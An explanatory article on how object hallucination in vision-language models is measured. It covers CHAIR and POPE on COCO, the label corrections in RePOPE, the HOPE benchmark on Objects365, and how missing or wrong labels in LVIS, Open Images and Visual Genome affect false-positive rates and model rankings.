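# Object hallucination benchmarks with more categories than COCO: LVIS, Objects365, Open Images, Visual Genome and nocaps

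## What is object hallucination, and how do the usual COCO tests measure it?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Object hallucination occurs when such a model says an object is in an image when it is not. Researchers mostly measure it with two tests, CHAIR and POPE, usually run on photographs from COCO, a dataset whose labels cover eighty kinds of object. LVIS, Objects365, Open Images and Visual Genome label hundreds or thousands of kinds, and nocaps includes images that show only objects outside COCO's list. A model that rarely invents a bench may still invent hats and candles, which COCO doesn't label, so tests on these other datasets can give different results.

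The first example in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) is a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioning model described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there is no bench in the photograph. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which is correct. Yet CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption resembles captions by human writers, gave 0.87 to the caption with the bench and 0.54 to the one without. Rohrbach and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise the mention of the bench. They also pointed to earlier work with visually impaired people, many of whom preferred correct captions to complete ones.

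*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates errors about objects from errors about their attributes (a round clock described as square) and errors about the scene (a cup described as to the left of a book when it is to the right). CHAIR and POPE test only whether an object is present.

### COCO and its eighty categories

COCO stands for Common Objects in Context. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and set out to label objects that a four-year-old would recognise. They drew 272 candidate categories from an older dataset, a list of frequent words for visible things, and the answers of children aged four to eight who were asked to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers then voted on how common, how useful and how distinct each category was,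 and kept 91. The 2014 release has outlines for objects in 80 of these.

The eighty categories, which *CoLLaVO* (2024) reprints in full, include people, ten animals (cat, dog, zebra and giraffe among them), ten foods, and assorted vehicles, furniture, kitchenware and sports equipment. The eleven categories dropped at the last stage are everyday objects. Lin and colleagues dropped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them to outline, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because workers found them ambiguous. Plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables. Blenders and hair brushes were too rare. Trees, pillows, candles, guitars, ladders, pigs and tomatoes were among the 272 candidates but did not make the list of 91. Sky, grass and street were excluded from the start because the dataset covers only countable things.

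A fixed list of this sort is called a category vocabulary. COCO's is short enough for exhaustive annotation, in which annotators check every image for every category. Eight crowd workers looked at each image, and a category counted as present at that stage if any one of them marked it. Later stages removed mistakes. Lin and colleagues estimated that this process caught over 99% of the categories present. This makes COCO attractive for hallucination tests, because if an image has no label for "bench", the tester can assume it contains no bench. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that this assumption is sometimes wrong.

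### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the measure CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It applies to free captioning, in which the tester asks for a description of the image without naming any object. The procedure for each caption is as follows:

1. Split the caption into words and turn plurals into singulars.
2. Look up each word in a list of synonyms and replace it with its COCO category. "Player" becomes "person". Two-word names get special care, so that a "hot dog" does not also count as a dog.
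3. Draw up the list of objects that are really in the image, by combining COCO's labels with the objects that appear in the human-written reference captions for the same image.
4. Mark as hallucinated every category from step 2 that is missing from the list in step 3.

The synonyms prevent false alarms. If the reference caption mentions a puppy and the model writes "dog", the model is right, and *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" as words that must all map to "dog". Step 3 needs both the labels and the captions because each has gaps. COCO has labels for dining tables but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call tables, so using the labels alone would count many correct mentions as errors. Using the captions alone would do the same, because people seldom mention everything they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that either source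 by itself gave a higher and less accurate hallucination rate.

Two figures come out of the comparison:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The caption about the woman on the phone mentions three COCO objects, since "woman" maps to person and "cell phone" and "bench" are already categories. One of the three is absent from the image, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. CHAIR_s is 1, because the only caption contains a hallucination. The second model's caption scores zero on both. If the test consisted of these two captions, CHAIR_i would be 1/5 and CHAIR_s 1/2. *THRONE* (2024) points out that CHAIR_s counts a caption with five hallucinated objects the same as a caption with one.

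The captioning models of 2018 had CHAIR_s scores from 7.4% to 17.7%. Today's models write far longer descriptions, so these scores are not directly comparable with recent ones. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, asked five vision-language models for detailed descriptions of COCO images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the five, 28.2% of the objects it described as present were absent. For the other four, the share was between 5.7% and 8.9%. Their measure is similar to CHAIR_i, but it uses a smaller synonym list and makes one important correction.

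CHAIR can count an object as hallucinated when a caption names it without claiming that it is there. For example, it registers people in "a bench for people to sit on" and cars in "no cars are visible". Hsu and colleagues found that it counts about half of all such mentions as hallucinations. It also miscounts words that do not refer to the object, such as "orange" for the colour. *CLOSE* (2026), a paper about a method for filtering hallucinated objects out of captions, applied rules for spotting these miscounts to captions of 500 COCO images by Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. The official CHAIR script had found 440 hallucinations, and the rules removed 127 of them. After filtering, 137 hallucinations were left, and the same rules removed 123 of those. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the paper wrote its own rules and checked them with a language model that read the sentences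 without the images. Still, as models improve, these miscounts may make up a larger share of their remaining CHAIR scores.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the original LLaVA model two near-identical instructions. Its CHAIR_i was 10.5% when asked for a "short caption" and 18.8% when asked for a "brief description", which led it to write longer captions. The wording also changed the order of models, as LLaVA hallucinated slightly less than MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction and slightly more under the second.

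### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues therefore replaced captions with existence probes, yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", in a benchmark called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). They picked 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each. Three are about labelled objects, so the right answer is yes, and three are about negatives, the categories that the benchmark treats as absent, so the right answer is no.

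A test of this kind is only as hard as its negatives, and POPE has three ways of choosing them:

- Random negatives are any three categories without a label in the image.
- Popular negatives are the three most common categories in the whole dataset that have no label in this image.
- Adversarial negatives are the three categories that most often turn up alongside the objects in the image and have no label in it.

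For a photograph of a pizza, a fork and a wine glass on a dining table, the random negatives might be zebra, skis and toothbrush, the popular negatives might be person, chair and car, and the adversarial negatives might be knife, cup and bowl. Li and colleagues used popular and adversarial negatives because of the errors they found in captions from four models. The ten most common COCO categories accounted for between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image, and the models also often hallucinated objects that usually accompany the visible ones. Each method of choosing negatives gives a set of 3,000 questions, and the 1,500 questions whose answer is yes are the same in all three sets.

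Scoring starts from four counts. A true positive is a yes about a present object and a false positive is a yes about an absent one; a true negative is a no about an absent object and a false negative is a no about a present one. From these come five standard figures:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers
- Precision = true positives ÷ all yes answers
- Recall = true positives ÷ all questions about present objects
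- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- Share of yes answers = all yes answers ÷ all answers

Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score. None of the five is a hallucination rate, though. For that one needs the false positive rate, the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with yes. Neuhaus and Hein published the raw counts for seventeen models, so it is easy to work out. Here is InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, under POPE's original labels:

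| Negatives | False positives (of 1,500) | False positive rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 4.0% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 48.7% |
| Popular | 229 | 15.3% | 89.1% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial | 361 | 24.1% | 84.7% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 58.8% |

The false positive rate grows sixfold from the first row to the last, while F1 falls by nine points. F1 can also rank a model that hallucinates less below one that hallucinates more. On the adversarial set, PaliGemma-3B, a smaller open model, answers yes for only 78 absent objects, about a fifth as many as InternVL2.5-26B. Its F1 is lower, at 84.7%, because it misses more of the objects that are present.

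The share of yes answers helps identify models that say yes regardless of the image. A model that always says yes gets 50% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%, which is high enough to hide the problem. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial sets in 2023. Li and colleagues called POPE more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65% over four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time on every set, and a model like that will score close to 66.7% under almost any wording. They have better evidence that probes and captions agree. Of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered no in the probes, none appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 the figure was 5 of 1,445.

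### What falls outside the list

Suppose a model captions the earlier photograph of the woman on the phone "A woman in a hat talks on a cell phone beside a mirror", though it shows no hat or mirror. Step 2 of CHAIR yields a person and a cell phone. Both are in the image, so CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s are zero, just as they are for the correct caption. "Hat" and "mirror" have no category, so they count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. *CLOSE*, which reports official CHAIR scores, notes that it leaves such words unjudged, and the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) names the closed list of eighty objects as a limit on where CHAIR applies. A method meant to reduce hallucination could therefore improve a model's CHAIR score by making it invent mirrors instead of benches.

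The synonym list makes the test even less precise because it maps many words to a smaller set of categories. Rohrbach and colleagues adapted theirs from *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), where "goat" is listed under sheep, "stool" under chair and "street sign" under stop sign. As a result, an invented goat in a field of sheep counts as correct, and a real street sign can count as a hallucinated stop sign unless a reference caption mentions it.

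POPE has a similar gap because its negatives come from COCO's eighty categories. No question covers a hat, a mirror or a candle, so a model that would wrongly say yes to all three is not penalized. The method does not require COCO. Li and colleagues also built versions on two other image collections, using an automatic segmentation tool to identify the objects, and later benchmarks test for objects from much larger vocabularies. But the COCO version is still the usual one. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) describes 500 random COCO images with eighty categories as the standard setup, and reports CHAIR and POPE.

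Researchers who look inside models for the causes of hallucination have particular reasons to keep using these tests. To find out whether an internal signal, such as how much attention a model pays to the image, correlates with hallucination, they need thousands of words, each labeled by whether the object is there. CHAIR supplies those labels automatically. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs its main comparison of seven detection methods on 5,000 COCO images because objects in captions offer "the clearest ground-truth labels" and because earlier papers used the same setting, which makes the results comparable. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, which researchers can try to flip by changing something inside the model. *Nullu* (2024), which edits a model's internal representations to suppress hallucination,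 uses POPE on COCO images to test whether the edit worked. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds on a technique for reading words out of a model's inner layers, makes about 160,000 training questions from COCO's categories and then tests on POPE's popular set, so its training and test questions draw on the same eighty categories.

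## How can a benchmark know that an object is absent?

A model's claim that a photograph shows a hat is a hallucination only if the photograph shows no hat. A "hat" label is good evidence that a hat is present, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that there is none, because an annotator may have overlooked a small hat, and in some datasets nobody looked for hats at all. POPE and CHAIR still rely on missing labels, which is reasonable on COCO because its annotators had only eighty categories to check.

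Checking every image for every category becomes less reasonable as the vocabulary grows. COCO's 2017 release has 164,000 images, so checking them all for eighty categories takes about 13 million decisions. Checking them for a thousand takes 164 million. Google's Open Images has 9.2 million images and a list of 19,794 classes, which would require about 180 billion decisions. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, add that people would struggle even to learn and remember so many classes. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, point out that exhaustive annotation forces a yes or a no for every category. With a thousand categories, many of these questions have no clear answer, and more money would not solve that problem. Annotators will disagree, for example, on whether a toy deer is a deer.

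### How one missed label distorts a score

In a hypothetical Objects365 image, annotators label six of the dataset's 365 categories and miss a seventh, a lamp in the corner. Of the 359 categories without a label, 358 are absent. A tester who picks one of the 359 at random will pick the lamp about 0.3% of the time. A single missed object therefore has almost no effect on randomly chosen negatives, and the effect shrinks as the list of categories grows.

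But random negatives from a long list are mostly very easy. Almost any model can tell that a living room contains no giraffe. To make the test harder, the tester might use a scorer, a program that estimates which categories are likely to be in the image, and ask about the six likeliest ones that have no label. HOPE, a successor to POPE, uses a scorer of this kind. Because the unlabeled lamp is in the image, a good scorer will tend to rank it high. If the lamp is among the six half the time, then on average 8.3% of the negatives are wrong (half of one in six), thirty times the rate for random ones. A perfect scorer would pick the lamp every time and get one negative in six wrong.

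How much this changes the measured false positive rate depends on the model. Let w be the share of negatives that are wrong, f the model's true false positive rate, and r the share of missed objects to which it correctly says yes. Then:

measured false positive rate = (1 − w) × f + w × r

With w = 1/12, as in the example, an invented model A that answers yes for 2% of absent objects and 95% of the objects that the annotators missed gets a measured rate of 9.8%. An invented model B that answers yes for 4% of absent objects and 40% of the missed ones gets 7.0%, so the model that hallucinates twice as often looks better. With random negatives (w = 1/359), the measured rates are 2.3% and 4.1%, which puts the models in the right order. Missed labels therefore raise the measured rate most for models that are best at detecting small and half-hidden objects.

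Caption scoring has the same problem. A CHAIR-style scorer counts a correct mention of the lamp as a hallucination unless a reference caption also mentions it. A model that describes the whole room in detail is more likely to mention the lamp, and so to be marked wrong, than one that stops at the sofa.

### What two people found in POPE's labels

Neuhaus and Hein measured how often this happens on COCO. Two people re-examined the 500 photographs in POPE and agreed on a new answer to each question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it isn't, and "ambiguous" if the answer depends on how one defines the object. The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses the wrong answers and drops the ambiguous questions.

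| Questions | POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all three sets | Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Random negatives | No | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular negatives | No | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial negatives | No | 2.2% | 7.3% |

POPE uses the same photographs in all three of its question sets, but its "no" answers are wrong about eight times as often for popular categories as for random ones, because common objects are more likely to be in a picture without anyone having noticed. The ratio is rough, since the 0.3% error rate for random categories amounts to only four or five of 1,500 questions. The annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw.

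The "yes" labels are, perhaps surprisingly, much less accurate than the "no" labels. COCO labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Perhaps the later labelling stages didn't remove every mistake from the first, where one worker's vote was enough to add a label.

Wrong "yes" labels also hide hallucinations. If an image shows only a scooter but is labelled as containing a motorcycle, POPE counts a "yes" to the motorcycle question as correct. RePOPE relabels about 140 such questions as "no", which nearly doubles the false positives of most models on the random set. InternVL2.5-26B, for example, goes from 60 to 111, and its false positive rate rises from 4.0% to 6.9%. On the adversarial set, its false positives fall from 361 to 317 and its rate from 24.1% to 21.2%, because the relabelling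 there also removes many negatives that were wrong or ambiguous.

The corrections reshuffle the ranking by F1, POPE's main score. Here are five of the seventeen models, with averages over the three sets:

| Model | F1 rank, POPE | F1 rank, RePOPE | False positives, POPE | False positives, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 217 | 215 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 86 | 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 16 | 197 | 213 |
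| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 40 | 44 |

The Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between the rankings of all seventeen models before and after relabelling, the correlation is 0.00 for F1 and 0.99 for the number of false positives.

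The difference comes mostly from the questions labelled "yes". PaliGemma2-3B answers "yes" less readily, and POPE marked it wrong for not calling a scooter a motorcycle. Once those questions are removed, its recall rises from 79.7% to 90.1%. InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily, so its recall rises less, from 93.5% to 99.0%. The seventeen F1 scores were already close together (from 85.7% to 90.1%), so small changes reordered them. RePOPE also relies on the judgement of two people, and others might disagree about which questions are ambiguous. Still, the false positive rate seems a much safer basis than F1 for ranking models by hallucination, at least on COCO, where few of the negatives are wrong. It would be less safe on a dataset whose annotations miss many objects.

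### Objects365: more categories, labelled in the same way

The datasets with larger vocabularies differ mainly in what a missing label implies. GQA, the last entry in this table, is a set of questions built on Visual Genome.

| Dataset | Object categories | Images | A missing label means | Usable negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | 365 | About 600,000 for training | Probably absent | Any category without a label |
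| LVIS | Over 1,000 | COCO's 164,000 | Unknown | Images in the category's negative set |
| Open Images | 600 with boxes | 9.2 million, of which 1.9 million have boxes | Unknown | Images where a person rejected the label |
| Visual Genome | Over 17,000 | 108,249 | Unknown | None without a new check |
| GQA | 1,702 | 113,000 | Unknown | None without a new check |

Objects365 is the closest to COCO in method. According to *Objects365*, annotators drew more than ten million boxes by hand in a three-step process, producing what was then the largest detection dataset "with full annotation". If the annotation really is full, a tester can build POPE on it without changes, and every image has more than 300 absent categories to use as negatives.

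Objects365 aimed for full annotation, but its annotators may still have missed some objects. COCO had the same aim with less than a quarter of the categories, and over 2% of its popular and adversarial negatives were wrong. Objects365 probably has at least as many mistakes per image. These mistakes hardly matter for random negatives, as in the lamp example. But a benchmark that uses Objects365 to find the absent objects models are most likely to report should have people check those negatives against the images, or at least check a sample and report the error rate.

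### LVIS: a separate check for each category

LVIS (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation) does not label every category in every image. Gupta and colleagues noticed that a fair test only needs each category to have some images where people know it is present and some where they know it is absent. The category "candle", for example, has a positive set of images, in which annotators have looked for every candle, and a negative set, in which they have confirmed that there are none. The dataset does not record whether any other image contains a candle. Gupta and colleagues call this a federated dataset because it amounts to a thousand small datasets, one per category, that share their images.

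The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. An annotator marks one object in an image and names it from a list. Later annotators see the earlier marks and must either add an object from a new category or skip the image, which leaves the queue after three skips. The team runs this stage twice and keeps only the categories that came up both times.
2. Five annotators check each name against its definition and mark all other objects of that category in the image. At this point the team cuts back the most common categories, so that no positive set contains more than 1% of all images.
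3. Annotators outline the objects. Others then check the outlines and whether any object of the category is still missing one. In 91% of cases, nothing is missing.
4. For the negative set, the team draws random images from outside the positive set and asks up to five people whether the category appears. A single yes is enough to throw the image out. The team continues until the negative set reaches 1% of all images.

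The starting list had 1,723 categories. Gupta and colleagues removed the ones that looked too inconsistent, and the first public release, which had about half of the planned images, had 1,230 categories.

The last step is the most useful to a tester because its negatives come from people who checked the image for that particular category, and one dissenting vote was enough to reject an image. But it produces few negatives per image. If a thousand categories each have a negative set of 1% of the images, an average image belongs to about ten negative sets. The 5,000 validation images have an average of 3.4 labelled categories each. So for a typical image, LVIS records whether an object is present or absent for only 13 or 14 categories out of a thousand.

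Treating the rest as absent would be a serious mistake, especially for the most common categories, because step 2 deliberately drops labels that annotators had already found. People account for 30% of all labelled objects in COCO, but at most 1% of LVIS images can be in the positive set for "person". A tester who built POPE's popular negatives from unlabelled LVIS categories would ask whether there is a person in photographs that contain people, and count each correct yes as a hallucination.

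A weakness of the verified negatives is that most are as easy as POPE's random negatives, because they come from random images. An image in the negative set for "wine glass" is more likely to show a street or a ski slope than a dining table set for a meal. The sets include some hard cases, but a tester has to find them, and each image has only about ten negatives to choose from.

### Open Images: labels proposed by a machine

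Open Images, which supplied the photographs for nocaps, has the opposite problem. Its negatives are few but often hard. Kuznetsova and colleagues collected freely licensed photographs from Flickr and removed those that also appeared elsewhere on the internet, which got rid of many simple pictures of single objects. For the validation and test images, an image classifier then estimated which of the 19,794 classes each one showed, and human annotators confirmed or rejected every class to which it gave a confidence above 0.5. Annotators also drew boxes for the 600 classes with a clear physical outline.

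A confirmed candidate becomes a positive label, a rejected one becomes a negative label, and the presence of any other object is unknown. Validation and test images have an average of 8.8 positive and 4.5 negative labels. In these images, a negative label means that a classifier predicted the object and a person rejected the prediction, so the negatives are plausible but absent objects, the kind needed to test for hallucination. The training negatives are more mixed because the team also sampled candidates with low scores. However, the negatives reflect the mistakes of a classifier from 2018 or earlier, and today's vision-language models may hallucinate different objects. Labels were also checked less thoroughly than in LVIS. Several people voted on difficult classes, but a single trained annotator could decide on easy ones, including the 600 with boxes.

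No person checked for objects that the classifier failed to propose. To estimate how many were missed, Kuznetsova and colleagues had two experts search 100 random images for unlabelled objects from the 600 classes. The existing labels covered only 43% of the classes present. Coverage rose to 59% when objects that were very small or mostly hidden or cut off were excluded.

A perfect caption would name exactly those of the 600 classes that are present in the image. If a tester took missing labels in these images as proof of absence, 57% of the correct mentions in such captions would count as hallucinations. Most captions name only prominent objects, so the error would usually be smaller, but it would still exceed any difference between good models. The next release, V5, raised the number of boxes per validation image from 4.9 to 7.3, which suggests that the gap has narrowed somewhat.

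Kuznetsova and colleagues compare the 59% with 83% for COCO, which they attribute to the original COCO paper. That paper's estimate for its category labels is over 99%, so the two COCO figures probably measure different things. RePOPE's low error rate for random negatives fits the 99% estimate better, though not perfectly.

When Kuznetsova and colleagues test object detectors, they ignore every detection of a class not known to be present or absent in the image. This rule affected the results more than any other change they made to the usual scoring method. A hallucination benchmark on Open Images needs the same rule, so its questions can cover only classes that a person has marked as present or absent in the image.

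### Visual Genome and GQA: names without a list

Visual Genome has by far the largest vocabulary of these datasets because it didn't limit objects to a fixed list of categories. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) used the 108,249 images that appear in both COCO and a larger collection of Flickr photographs. Crowd workers drew boxes around parts of each image and wrote a short phrase about each part, such as "yellow fire hydrant", until the image had fifty phrases. Other workers then picked out the objects in each phrase. The average image has about 21 labeled objects.

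The workers could use any words they liked, so the team mapped the names to WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The resulting number of categories is unclear, because Krishna and colleagues give over 17,000 in one place, 18,136 in another and 76,340 in a third. The largest number probably counts different names for the same thing separately.

In Visual Genome, a missing label is almost no evidence that an object is absent. Workers described whatever caught their eye and did not have to record what was missing, and the instructions steered them away from the obvious. The software rejected any phrase too similar to an earlier one for the same image or to one of the hundred most common phrases in the dataset, so that "sky is blue" would not appear everywhere. This is a good way to collect varied descriptions, but a photograph that shows the sky may have no label for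 it because phrases about the sky were too common to pass the filter.

GQA adds questions to Visual Genome's labels, including many whose answer is no. Software generates the questions by filling in templates, for example "Is there a bag to the right of the green door?" *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) cleaned up the Visual Genome names and reduced them to 2,690 classes, including attributes such as "red" and relations such as "holding". *Graphhopper* (2021), which describes a method for answering GQA's questions, counts 1,702 object classes.

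To write a question whose answer is no, the software needs a decoy, something plausible that is not in the image. If the labels say that a girl is eating cake, the question might be whether she is eating ice cream. Hudson and Manning choose decoys that often occur with the subject of the question and with the other objects in the scene. POPE's adversarial negatives use the same idea, but here the labels are incomplete by design, so a more plausible decoy is more likely to be in the picture without any worker having described it. Their account of how the software picks decoys doesn't mention a person checking the picture. The ice cream question is relatively safe because a girl eating cake is probably not also eating ice cream, but if the question is whether there is a cup on the table, nothing similar makes an unlabeled cup unlikely.

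A POPE-style benchmark could take its "yes" questions from Visual Genome or GQA with some confidence, since people saw those objects, but it would need new annotations for its "no" questions.

### When two names fit one object

Suppose that the labels are complete and a model says "boat" where the only label is "canoe". The model is right, but a program that looks for the word "boat" will find a hallucination. COCO mostly avoids this because its eighty categories are meant to exclude one another. Long lists cannot avoid it, and Gupta and colleagues distinguish three cases:

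- Two categories may overlap in part. A toy deer belongs under "toy" and under "deer", although few other members of either category do.
- One may include the other, as "vehicle" includes "car".
- They may be synonyms, like "backpack" and "rucksack".

LVIS handles synonyms by making each category a WordNet entry, which covers all words for the same thing. It doesn't resolve the other two cases, so an object may have several correct labels but be annotated with only one. The verified negative sets prevent most of the resulting errors. An annotator asked whether an image contains a boat will presumably say yes if it shows a canoe, which keeps the image out of the negative set for "boat".

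Open Images has a hierarchy of classes, and its annotators often drew a box only for the most specific one. If a training image had labels for animal, zebra and car, the team deleted "animal" before anyone drew boxes. A man gets a box as "man" but not also as "person". A tester who looked only at the boxes would conclude that a photograph of a zebra contains no animal. Because the hierarchy is public, testers can fix this by counting every label for all the classes above it as well. Kuznetsova and colleagues do this when they score detectors, so a football helmet also counts as a helmet.

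Inferring a specific category from a general one is harder than the reverse. A "dog" label doesn't show whether the dog is a corgi, so "corgi" is unknown rather than absent.

Annotators also mix up some categories. When an expert checked boxes for 150 Open Images classes, only 1.1% of all boxes had the wrong name, but the errors were concentrated in a few classes. In the class "bidet", 86% of the boxes had the wrong name, usually because they showed toilets. For "cello" the figure was 55%, mostly violins, and for "coffee table" it was 35%. A model's correct report of a violin might count as a false positive because the violin is labeled as a cello.

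A benchmark can avoid these problems by leaving out decoys that are too similar to what is in the image. For each concept in GQA, Hudson and Manning listed others that are too close to serve as decoys, such as pink for orange. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the most informative questions. If a model reports a cello whenever someone plays a violin, a benchmark that has no questions about cellos in those images will miss the error. Where the distinction matters, there is no good substitute for having someone who knows both instruments check the photograph.

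RePOPE suggests that even COCO, with its short list of categories, has more ambiguity than one would expect. The ambiguous questions include whether a teddy bear is a bear (COCO has a category for each), whether a motorcycle counts as a motorised bicycle, and whether airport vehicles are cars. Among the questions labelled "no", more than twice as many are ambiguous as are wrongly labelled.

### A longer list for the same photographs

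If a model hallucinates more on Open Images than on COCO, the cause could be the unfamiliar categories, the photographs or differences in label quality. The photographs were selected differently and may be more cluttered or less like the model's training data. A comparison between COCO and Objects365 has the same problem.

LVIS makes it possible to separate these causes because Gupta and colleagues relabelled COCO's images, and all eighty COCO categories have a counterpart in LVIS. A tester can ask about benches, a COCO category, in images where annotators confirmed there are none, and do the same for candles, which are not a COCO category. Both sets of images are drawn at random from the same pool and labelled by the same procedure. If the model has a higher false-positive rate for candles than for benches, the photographs and the labelling are unlikely to be the reason. The validation images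 suit this test because the target was about 50 negatives per category, whereas the team keeps the negative sets for the test images secret. Fifty is too few for a precise rate on any one category, but enough to compare the COCO categories as a group with the other thousand or so.

Some evidence suggests that changing the labelling method does not by itself distort results. Gupta and colleagues took three object detectors trained on COCO and scored them on COCO's categories twice, once with the original labels and once with the LVIS labels. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, was 38.2 with the COCO labels and 38.8 with the LVIS labels for the first detector, 40.6 and 40.9 for the second, and 47.8 and 48.6 for the third. The ranking stayed the same, even though the LVIS labels leave most combinations of image and category unknown. Three detectors are a small sample, and results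 for detectors that draw boxes may not apply to models that answer questions, but the comparison supports the idea that a small number of verified answers per category can replace exhaustive annotation.

Visual Genome also uses COCO images and labels many more kinds of objects in them, but it cannot support this comparison because it doesn't record which objects are absent. LVIS doesn't remove every difference either. Many models have been trained on COCO's photographs, often with questions or captions about the original eighty categories, so they may have had more training in answering "no" about an absent COCO object, such as a bench, than about one that only LVIS labels, such as a candle.

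## What happens when yes-or-no questions draw on more categories?

A longer category list can make yes-or-no questions about objects easier or harder, depending on how the tester picks the absent objects to ask about. Suppose a photograph of a living room contains six COCO objects, which leaves 74 COCO categories absent. Suppose also that 15 of these, such as a vase or a remote control, would fit the room, and that a model wrongly answers yes for 20% of them and for 1% of the other 59. A tester who picks absent categories at random will measure an average false positive rate of 4.9%. On a list of 365 categories, perhaps 40 of the 359 absent ones would fit the room. If the model's two error rates stay the same, the measured rate drops to 3.1%, because a larger share of the randomly picked categories are objects that don't fit a living room, such as tractors and penguins.

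A tester who picks the most misleading negatives should get the opposite result, a higher rate on the longer list, because the six most misleading objects out of 40 are probably more misleading than the six most misleading out of 15. If the tester asks about every absent category, the model gives 3.6 wrong yes answers on the short list and 11.2 on the long one. Existing benchmarks use all three designs, and depending on the design, the same model can appear to hallucinate less, more, or three times as much on the longer list for the same photograph.

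### HOPE: six misleading negatives from 365 categories

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, argue that POPE has become too easy for current models, partly because it selects negatives using statistics for the whole dataset rather than the content of each image. Their benchmark, HOPE, uses 2,000 random images from the validation set of Objects365, whose 365 categories include all eighty from COCO. For each image, the team picked six labelled objects and six categories without a label, and asked POPE's usual question about each.

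Ideally, the six negatives would be the ones that the tested model is most likely to fall for. Finding them would mean asking every model about every category, and each model would end up with a different test. Xie and colleagues instead give each absent category a score that estimates how misleading it is, and take the six with the highest scores. They tried three ways of scoring:

- **Co-occurrence** is the share of images with a given present object that also contain the absent one. If 400 of 1,000 photographs with a keyboard also show a mouse, then "mouse" scores 0.4 for a photograph with a keyboard and no mouse. POPE chooses its adversarial negatives on the same principle.
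- **Name similarity** compares the name of the absent category with the names of the present objects. The comparison uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which turns both pictures and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to things that belong together.
- **Image match** uses CLIP to compare the name of the absent category with the photograph itself. Two photographs with the same labelled objects can therefore get different negatives.

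A long category list matters most for name similarity. Xie and colleagues note that "person" has no close counterpart among COCO's eighty categories, so a model has little to confuse it with.

The six models tested are open and have seven or eight billion parameters. Each cell in the last three columns gives precision and then F1, in percent. Recall is the same for all three sets because they share the same questions about present objects.

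| Model | Recall | Co-occurrence | Name similarity | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 77.0 | 81.9 / 79.4 | 76.5 / 76.7 | 71.5 / 74.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 79.9 | 81.2 / 80.5 | 77.7 / 78.8 | 72.4 / 75.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.4 | 85.9 / 79.7 | 80.9 / 77.5 | 76.5 / 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.4 | 86.8 / 77.7 | 85.3 / 77.1 | 81.4 / 75.5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 76.1 | 84.5 / 80.1 | 81.8 / 78.9 | 77.7 / 76.9 |
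| InternVL3 8B | 80.6 | 83.7 / 82.1 | 80.1 / 80.4 | 77.0 / 78.8 |

On the co-occurrence set, Qwen2.5-VL has the highest precision of the six models (86.78%) and the lowest F1 (77.73%). It rarely answers yes about an absent object, but it misses 30% of the labelled objects. InternVL3 has the highest F1, although it answers yes about absent objects about one and a half times as often as Qwen2.5-VL.

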